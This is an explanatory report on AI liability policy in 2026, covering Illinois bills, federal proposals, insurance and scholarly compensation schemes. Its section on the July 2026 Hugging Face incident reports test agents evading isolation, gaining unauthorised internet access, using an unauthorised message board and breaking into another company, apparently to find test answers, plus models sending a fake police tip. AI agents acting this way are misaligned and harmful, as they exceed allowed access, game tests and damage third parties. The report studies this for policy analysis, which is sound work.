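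In the same month, OpenAI joined Anthropic in backing SB 315, a revised version of the bill Anthropic had preferred. Transformer reported that this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had supported compulsory outside audits in a state bill, and suggested that OpenAI might have come to take the risks more seriously or might simply have noticed the political mood.

### The law that passed instead

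The Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May by 52 votes to 5, after negotiations over amendments that involved Anthropic and Senate Republicans, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Illinois Senate Passes SB 315* (2026). The House passed it unanimously the following week, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. SB 3444 had meanwhile missed its last committee deadline. The Senate returned it to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the bill's official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). It was still there in July, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker.

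The new law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers similar risks to SB 3444 but gives developers no immunity in return for disclosure. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they have. The auditor can see unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and must receive the same fee whatever it finds. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

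The penalties are small for companies of this size. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so victims cannot sue a developer for breaking it. They can still sue for negligence, and an audit report showing that a developer ignored its own safety plan would be useful evidence.

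Daniel Didech, the law's House sponsor, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, and said governments had responded to the risks of each by building safeguards (Daily Herald). In 2001 the airlines got money and a liability cap along with safeguards, whereas Illinois gave AI developers only the new rules.

OpenAI continued to support state safety laws. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI endorsed the nearly identical laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism". In August 2026, a month after its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, it publicly backed California's SB 53. An expert told Fortune (2026) that this might also help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors.

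### The federal RISE Act

Legislators had considered trading disclosure for immunity before the Illinois bill. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in the US Senate. It would have protected developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers used their AI products to serve clients.

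The RISE Act required more openness than SB 3444. Developers had to publish a description of each model and the instructions that governed its behaviour, and keep both up to date. They could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and had to justify each redaction in writing, according to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*.

Lummis said the RISE Act was not "blanket immunity", because professionals would remain responsible for their advice. A patient harmed by a doctor who relied on a faulty AI diagnosis could still sue the doctor, who would normally have insurance. Under SB 3444, victims of a biological attack would have no insured professional to sue, and the attackers would probably be dead, in prison or unable to pay. The RISE Act would not have protected a developer after such an attack, because terrorists are not professionals serving clients. By April 2026 the RISE Act had no co-sponsors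 and had made no progress.

### Who would pay for a $5 billion attack

Suppose a group uses an AI model to make a biological weapon and releases it in Chicago. The weapon kills or seriously injures several hundred people, causing $3 billion of harm to them and their families, and contaminates buildings, causing another $2 billion of damage. The developer had a filter to block requests for help with such weapons, but an engineer accidentally disabled it during an update and nobody checked, which is ordinary carelessness. The developer has $1 billion of liability insurance and enough other assets to pay the rest.

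Under SB 3444, the developer would owe nothing if it had met the publication conditions, unless victims had evidence of recklessness. They might show, for example, that a manager knew the filter was off and released the update anyway. A developer that checked its safeguards less often would be less likely to have such evidence in its files.

Under ordinary negligence law, the victims could recover the full $5 billion if they proved that the developer's carelessness had helped cause the attack. The developer would argue that the terrorists' crime was the real cause, as the airlines and Boeing did after 9/11. That argument would be weaker if the developer ran the model on its own servers and could have refused the request. The two sides would probably settle. If they settled at the rate most 9/11 property claimants accepted in 2010, about 27 cents per dollar claimed, the victims would receive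 about $1.4 billion.

Under a law like that of 2001, a public fund would compensate the injured and the bereaved, and the developer's $1 billion of insurance would be left for the owners of the buildings. If all the injured and bereaved chose the fund and it covered their losses in full, and if any lawsuit ended in a verdict, the costs would fall as follows:

| Rule | Developer and its insurers pay | Taxpayers pay | Victims go without |
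|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | $0 | $0 | $5 billion |
| Negligence law, victims win | $5 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Negligence law, victims lose | $0 | $0 | $5 billion |
| Cap and fund, building owners win | $1 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Cap and fund, building owners lose | $0 | $3 billion | $2 billion |

The victims' own insurance might cover part of their losses, but under SB 3444 their insurers could not recover that money from the developer either.

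Negligence law gives victims the most if they win and the developer can pay. The largest developers could probably pay $5 billion, since Transformer reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was about to raise $30 billion from investors. A smaller developer might go bankrupt before paying, and victims would then get much more from the fund than from a lawsuit.

SB 3444 would also have reduced developers' incentive to take precautions, because they would have known about the immunity in advance. A careless developer would have saved nothing in damages by adopting a safety measure that halved the risk of this attack. Weil made this objection when he told Politico that the threat of liability gives companies an incentive to worry about such risks.

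Immunity in advance could also make it harder for victims to get a compensation fund after a disaster. The airlines needed Congress to limit lawsuits against them in 2001, but a developer that was already immune would not need that help.

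## How US governments responded to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents

Within a week of Illinois enacting its audit law on 6 July 2026, AI models built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, and they were apparently looking for the answers to the test. It was running them as agents, meaning that they could take actions on a computer with little human direction, and had tried but failed to isolate them from the internet. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a complaint summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets.

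Nobody told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, and no outsider used them as a tool, so this was not a misuse attack. The harm was far smaller than in 2001, with no reported deaths and no industry in danger of collapse. The incident is evidence of how officials react when an AI company's product does serious damage to someone else.

### OpenAI's account and the question of compensation

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing. OpenAI admitted its involvement on 21 July and published a full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it should never have happened.

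The account contains several admissions that would help anyone trying to prove negligence:

- In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised message board and saw agents getting internet access they were not meant to have. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.
- OpenAI had not applied the safeguards on its public products to these tests.
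- It had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. Its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The families who sued the airlines spent years looking for this kind of evidence, but OpenAI published its own about six weeks after the July attack. OpenAI could still dispute what the evidence proves. For example, its monitoring software may be better now than it was then.

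OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate independently. OpenAI limited their work to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The independent review therefore did not cover the warning signs in May or OpenAI's response after 19 July.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and for records of what the agents had done, according to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*. He made the request on social media, not as a legal claim. OpenAI's August account describes many changes to security and training but no payment to Hugging Face.

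OpenAI paused some training of models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run for such models was still on hold in late August. It said the security work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", and presented the pause as its own decision.

### The first demands from the states

State attorneys general acted before Congress did. A coalition of attorneys general from 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Iowa Attorney General said the members believed OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe posed an imminent risk of substantial harm to their states. On 24 August Alabama, a coalition member, announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI for information (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches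 Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

Criticism of OpenAI came from both parties. The attorneys general of Iowa, Pennsylvania and Alabama were Republicans, and Rob Bonta of California, who later sued the company, is a Democrat.

### The Senate talks on a duty of care

In September, three senators were negotiating a bill on the most capable AI models: Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed the terms that Reuters had obtained from Senate aides and others close to the talks.

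The bill would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

Judge Hellerstein had to decide in 2003 whether the airlines owed a duty to people on the ground. A statute could establish before an attack whether AI developers owe such a duty, but how much it helped victims would depend on who could enforce it. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. If only the secretary could act on a breach, victims would still rely on ordinary negligence law.

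The override could also benefit developers, and OpenAI had been asking for uniform rules since 2025. If the override covered the safety laws of California and Illinois, developers would no longer have to comply with them. The senators were therefore discussing tighter federal control in exchange for fewer state rules, but they had not agreed how much power the federal government would have.

They also disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess and said in September that he might hold one. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

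### The administration's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration instead argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). President Trump also rejected new safeguards but said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of control.

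On 9 October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents immediately and repair any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the task force threatened consequences but did not specify them.

Existing law may not support this approach. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts without instructions. Stanciuc reported a warning from Gabriel Weil, one of the law professors who had criticised SB 3444, that nobody might be legally responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

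Victims could still sue for negligence. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts were unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers, at least if they considered the technology socially useful. Claimants would have to show that a developer was careless in testing, releasing or monitoring its AI, and courts have few standards for judging that because the industry is still working out which precautions are reasonable. Anat Lior of Drexel University was more optimistic, comparing such cases to a driverless car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault without examining the software.

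Lior's argument fits the Hugging Face attack fairly well, because a model under test should not break into another company. It would be less useful after a misuse attack. The model would have done what its user asked, so the victims would have to prove that the developer should have made it refuse.

### The Senate push of 30 September

On 30 September several senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The liability would cover misuse of the models, so a developer whose model had helped a terrorist could in principle be liable.

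Criminal liability would go well beyond anything the airlines faced under the Stabilization Act. It could change how executives behave, because they cannot insure themselves against prison. Its effect would depend largely on the standard of fault, since a law that punished only deliberate or reckless conduct would have little effect on a developer that had merely been careless.

Stanciuc reports that a narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Before the July attack, Hawley had joined Senator Richard Durbin in proposing the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims (Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). At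 that time, senators concentrated on harm to children and other chatbot users.

### Trahan's CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the strictest civil proposal on 7 October. The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would hold developers responsible for harm their agents cause, even if the developers had taken reasonable care.

Suppose an agent escapes from a test and does $50 million of damage to another company, even though its developer took every precaution that experts recommended. The developer would owe nothing under negligence law but $50 million under the CLAIM Act. The other company would not need to find out what went wrong at the developer, and the developer would have a reason to look for safety measures beyond the usual ones.

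*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the Act would make it easier for third parties to sue, which would include a company in Hugging Face's position. The Act might do less for victims of a misuse attack, because Trahan's announcement (Targeted News Service) presents it as a response to harms that developers' agents cause. A person who follows a chatbot's instructions to make a weapon has not obviously used an agent.

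Trahan's draft concerns lawsuits. Her previous proposal, written in June with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would have set rules requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the plan did too little about advanced AI. The two drafts are compatible, since a developer could follow federal safety rules and also pay for any harm its agents did.

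The CLAIM Act was a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government stop a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Some critics said the bill let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable.

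The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that under Anthropic's bill the government would have to prove a model's risk to a court before blocking it. In the version the senators discussed in September, the government would block the model first, and the company would then have to go to court. A case can take months, and during that time a model whose danger was unproven could stay on sale under Anthropic's bill but not under the senators' version.

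Anthropic had a particular reason to want this protection, because the government had forced it to withdraw two models in June without going to court. Its draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it. The reported dispute was about the government's power over models, not damages, so the draft is better evidence of how developers want to limit regulation than of whether they want protection from lawsuits.

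### California's lawsuit

Bonta's office announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November, almost four months after OpenAI disclosed its role. Bonta accused the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and endangering people by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Xinhua reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

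The suit relies on two laws that are not specific to AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights a community shares, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct put critical infrastructure and the public at risk. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he challenges (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

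Bonta is also asking for restitution of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The size of the penalty would depend on what the court counted as one violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents once for each defendant, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That penalty would be trivial for OpenAI. If the court instead counted a million misled customers, the penalty would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. But the changes to OpenAI's testing could matter more than the penalty, because they could slow the development of new models.

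California called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). In the 9/11 case, Hellerstein asked only whether the airlines could foresee the general kind of harm that screening exists to prevent. OpenAI isolated its models to stop them from attacking other computers, so under his reasoning it would have had difficulty arguing that the attack was unforeseeable. But California is suing under different laws, and his ruling does not bind a California court.

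OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the company's published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. His objection to OpenAI being singled out is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the allegation that the company misled the public. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults.

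The proposals and the lawsuit would work in different ways:

| Measure | Effect on liability | Effect on AI models | State law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate talks, September | A duty of care | Government could block unsafe releases | Overridden | No text by mid-September |
| Senate push, 30 September | Civil and criminal liability for makers and users | None reported | No override reported | Proposal |
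| CLAIM Act, 7 October | Developer pays even if it was careful | None reported | No override reported | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's bill, 16 October | None reported | Government must prove imminent catastrophic risk in court | Partly overridden | Under revision |
| California's suit, 16 November | Penalties, restitution and loss of profits | Court could order safer practices | The basis of the suit | Pending |

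Congress had enacted none of the proposals by early December. In 2001 it had rescued the airlines in 11 days.

### The export controls of June

The federal government had acted much faster in June, over two models that had done no reported damage. The Center for American Progress traces the episode to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. Trump delayed an executive order that would have set up voluntary reporting of new models, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that a few weeks later he issued a slimmer order that explicitly ruled out compulsory licences.

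The June order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). But on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed US approval before foreign nationals could use its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both.

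Lutnick relied on export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. This was the first time the government had enforced them to control access to an AI model, according to an earlier article in Lawfare. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether the law allowed this use.

Concerns raised by Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly prompted the order. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that other models on the market carried the same risk, and that one narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* also quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, who called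 the move "baffling".

The government eased its restrictions about two weeks later, when Lutnick let selected partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 (Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). He lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026), and Anthropic restored both models the next day. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October article and the Center for American Progress both describe the result as licensing in practice, because developers know the government can act against them if they refuse to cooperate.

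The federal government was harsher with Anthropic over a possible danger than with OpenAI over an actual break-in. Differences between the two cases partly explain this. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was for OpenAI's internal use, so there was no public release to block, and export controls deal with foreign access rather than accidents at home. Still, the comparison suggests that the amount of damage does not reliably predict how severely officials will react.

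### Whether anyone proposed a shield

None of the official responses described here included a liability cap, a public compensation fund or financial aid for OpenAI. The closest thing to legal protection was the override of state AI laws discussed in the Senate talks. It would have freed developers from some state rules, but they would also have taken on a federal duty of care. Outside government, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggested copying part of the terrorism insurance programme to estimate AI losses.

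Before the attack, the White House had proposed in its early 2026 legislative framework that developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and that Congress should avoid open-ended liability rules that could generate too many lawsuits (The Fulcrum). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, took nearly the opposite position that March in a draft bill that would have given both developers and the businesses that deploy AI a duty to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

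The White House principle covers misuse attacks. If Congress wrote it into law without an exception for negligence, the careless developer in the earlier example of a $5 billion attack on Chicago would owe nothing. The law would then protect AI developers far more than the 2001 cap protected airlines.

Bessent's statement in September seems to contradict this, since a creator that is liable for what it builds might have to pay for misuse too. The two positions are consistent if developers are liable for what their models do unprompted and criminals are liable for how they use the models. In that case, the administration's support for liability after the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence of how it would treat a developer whose model was misused in an attack. The framework would still let states enforce their own consumer protection and public safety laws, so suits like California's might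 still be allowed.

### How far a small incident is a guide

Some of this evidence supports the view that governments would restrict an AI company after a disaster. Republicans and Democrats both wanted developers to face more liability, and state officials began investigating within weeks. The administration opposed new rules but threatened companies that were slow to report incidents. In June it had taken two models off the market within days, before anyone was hurt. An attack that killed hundreds of people would presumably produce stronger demands for such action.

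OpenAI did not face in July the conditions that had led Congress to protect the airlines. The airlines had lost most of their passengers and faced claims that seemed likely to exceed their insurance, whereas OpenAI's services kept running. The only large known request on Hugging Face's behalf was for $100 million in computing power. OpenAI did not need protection from bankruptcy, so the absence of a rescue is weak evidence that governments would refuse one.

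It was also easier to treat the airlines as victims after 11 September because most public anger went to al-Qaeda. In July 2026 there was no outside attacker to blame, and OpenAI's own account described its mistakes. If someone misused an AI system to carry out an attack, the developer could blame the attacker, as the airlines could.

Restrictions on a developer would not rule out a rescue. Congress capped the airlines' liability in September 2001 and took passenger screening away from them that November. The response to the Hugging Face attack is reasonable evidence that officials would seek more control over a developer after a misuse attack. It is much weaker evidence of what they would do if claims exceeded what the developer could pay.

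## Proposals for who should pay after an AI catastrophe

As the law stood in late 2026, victims of a misuse attack would probably have to prove that the AI developer was negligent. Even if they won, the developer might have little insurance. Legal scholars, campaigners and insurers have proposed several other ways to divide the loss. They disagree about how much the developer should bear and who should pay what it cannot.

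### What victims would have to prove

Suppose a company releases a model without checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says the company could plausibly be liable under existing US law. The victims would have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable care, and that the criminal could not have made or used the worm if the model had been unavailable or had had reasonable safeguards.

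Proving the link between the model and the harm could be difficult. Victims may never learn that an attacker used AI, let alone which company made it. If the attacker consulted three models and a textbook, each developer could argue that the other sources would have been enough.

The developer would also argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause. Courts increasingly accept this defence only if the defendant could not have foreseen the crime, and AI companies have warned about misuse for years. But judges can interpret foreseeability broadly or narrowly. Some have protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought liability would harm society, though states have differed on this. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability for a very large disaster because they consider an "enormous" bill unfair. Victims of the same attack could therefore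 win in one state and lose in another.

Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Some people in the industry think developers should owe nothing for misuse, a view he calls indefensible. He wants courts to keep negligence as the main rule because it is flexible enough to cover a developer that let thieves steal its model or gave a dangerous one to the wrong customer, cases that product liability might not cover. He would also let a jury infer carelessness when a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, as it might by helping a stranger make a nerve agent. Victims would then have to search for less evidence inside the company.

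The case against Boeing after 11 September shows how negligence differs from strict liability. Judge Hellerstein let claimants argue that Boeing had failed to take a precaution by making its cockpit doors too weak. If Boeing had been strictly liable for any harm done with its planes, it would have owed damages for the attacks even if its doors had been excellent. Many people would find that unfair, because Boeing had sold the planes years before and had no say in who boarded them. The comparison therefore supports an argument against strict liability more strongly for developers that have given their models away than for those that still control access to them.

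### What insurers now exclude

OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. That would cover less than 1 percent of a $40 billion loss. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers that a company owns and funds to cover its own risks. A captive adds no outside money unless it buys insurance from another insurer.

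Businesses that use AI may soon lose cover too. Insurers wrote most current policies before generative AI spread, and those policies generally cover it by default. In 2026 more than 60 property and casualty insurers applied to exclude AI from future policies, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A firm sued for selling the ingredients used in a chemical attack could lose its insurance if the victims' complaint mentioned that the attackers had used a chatbot.

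Not all insurers have adopted the exclusions yet. AIG sought permission for one but says it has no current plans to use it, and ordinary liability policies still generally cover injuries and physical damage from faulty AI. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is forming.

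They may be right about everyday losses, such as those from a chatbot's bad advice. But specialist AI policies pay no more than $50 million per customer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that private insurers could, with difficulty, cover a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, but not a much larger one. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has little reason to understate what insurers can do.

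### Strict liability for catastrophic harm

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, published a model bill in July 2026 for legislators to copy. The bill would make a frontier developer pay for all catastrophic harm its model caused, however careful the developer had been, according to the institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). Harm would count as catastrophic if it included at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

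Some of these thresholds match those in SB 3444, the failed Illinois immunity bill. If a biological attack killed 100 people, the institute's bill would make the developer pay for all the harm, whereas the Illinois bill would have shielded a developer that met its conditions from liability. The institute's cut-off would be just as arbitrary, because families bereaved by a slightly smaller attack would have to prove negligence.

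Under the bill, victims could collect the full amount from any frontier developer that had helped build the model, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. A developer that released a model for anyone to download would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. Businesses that only use a model would owe nothing, and developers could not pass the cost to them by contract.

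The institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when a few companies hold the evidence. It also compares frontier AI to explosives and toxic chemicals, which remain dangerous even when handled carefully. Courts in negligence cases look for a missing precaution, so Gabriel Weil, one of the law professors who criticised SB 3444, thinks they might excuse a developer that took every known precaution with a model it should never have released. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the release itself as careless. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

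Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for the harm their models do but could not charge for all the good they do. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers, but it also helps everyone who repairs the flaws before attackers exploit them. A developer liable for every successful attack might remove this ability, even if it prevents more attacks than it enables. Some of his other examples, such as a model that teaches a thief to code, would rarely reach the institute's thresholds.

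He also argues that strict liability works badly when the harm is larger than everything the developer owns. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of harm, and three safety programmes it could buy. These are the resulting costs under strict liability:

| Programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Developer's price plus expected liability | Price plus expected harm to everyone |
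|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A developer that looked only at its own costs would choose the basic programme, at a cost of $60 million. Negligence law might do better if courts considered the advanced programme reasonable care, because the developer could then buy it for $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster. But if courts demanded the comprehensive programme, buying the basic one and risking a lost lawsuit would be cheaper. Neither rule would make the developer buy the programme that is best for everyone, because the developer can never lose more than $5 billion.

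### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's solution to this problem is to charge developers for catastrophes that almost happen. Suppose a group uses a model to make a pathogen, but police arrest them after an early release that does $10 million of harm. If the attack had a 5 percent chance of doing $40 billion of harm, the expected loss was:

5% × $40 billion = $2 billion

A court could add that amount to the damages as punishment. A developer with $10 billion could pay it but could not pay for the full catastrophe. If courts did this consistently, developers would have a reason to prevent disasters that would bankrupt them.

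The 5 percent figure would be hard to set, because a jury would have to estimate the odds of something that did not happen, and a small change in its estimate would move the damages by hundreds of millions of dollars. US courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so legislators might have to change the law. Developers would also have a strong reason to keep near misses quiet. Ramakrishnan warns that lawsuits already discourage companies from investigating the risks of their own products. Punitive damages would do nothing for the victims if the first serious attack succeeded.

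### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear pattern

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes adapting the law on nuclear accidents to AI. Developers would be strictly liable for a defined class of AI disasters, but only up to a cap. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, not its suppliers or customers. Every developer would have to carry insurance for this liability.

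Congress capped the airlines' liability at the insurance they already had. Trout would instead set the cap well above what a developer could pay from its own assets and require the developer to insure up to that level, so victims could collect more than they could from an uninsured company with no cap. He suggests that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would probably not make anyone more careful.

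In the example above, an insurer covering the whole $200 billion would charge at least the expected annual loss, which is $2 billion with the basic programme and $200 million with the comprehensive one. The developer would then buy the comprehensive programme, because it would pay for the risk through its premiums whether or not a disaster happened. Trout adds that competition may favour the companies that most underestimate the danger, and that a premium would force them to pay based on an outsider's estimate.

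He also expects insurers to act as inspectors, as they do in the nuclear industry. US nuclear operators run a joint body that inspects plants and shares safety advice. When one power company ignored its warnings, the body passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

Nobody sells this much insurance. The cap Trout mentions is more than 600 times OpenAI's reported coverage. He expects the government to reinsure or indemnify the risks that private insurers cannot take on.

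The plan may also suit accidents better than attacks. Nuclear insurers can inspect a reactor and the people who run it, but an AI insurer cannot inspect millions of users. Trout and his co-authors (2026) concede that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the same kind of liability as a rule for a narrow set of catastrophic "accidents", which might not include a deliberate attack. Insurers could still reduce the risk by testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests, even if they could not price it well.

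Insurance against hacking has a discouraging record. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work CSIS discusses, found that insurers competed on price instead of demanding better security, and may have helped finance the criminals by paying ransoms. Trout thinks AI would be different because insurers would have to pool their money to cover such large risks and so would not compete.

### Making other developers and investors pay

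*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) proposes that the rest of the industry pay what the responsible developer could not. Similarly, when an insurer fails, US states make the surviving insurers pay its customers' claims. Each AI company's share would depend on its riskiness, calculated from factors such as computing power and revenue.

Friedman wants competitors to watch each other. A company that might have to pay for a rival's disaster has a reason to share safety tools and press the rival to slow down. He would normally require the responsible company to use up its own money first, so that it could not take risks at its rivals' expense.

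One weakness of the plan is that its formula measures size better than safety, so a large, careful company could owe more than a small, reckless one. Companies would also struggle to monitor rivals that guard their research closely, and might need an exemption from competition law to do it. All of them could face the bill just as customers were abandoning AI, much as passengers avoided every airline in September 2001.

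Friedman would consider letting the responsible company survive if, for example, it was close to a safety breakthrough, in which case its competitors would be paying to rescue it.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the industry. An insurer borrows from investors at a high interest rate and puts the money in a trust. The investors get it back unless a catastrophe happens, in which case the insurer uses some or all of it to pay claims. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* notes that some writers think these bonds could help insure AI, as they do climate risk. It also notes that there is little historical data for pricing AI disasters.

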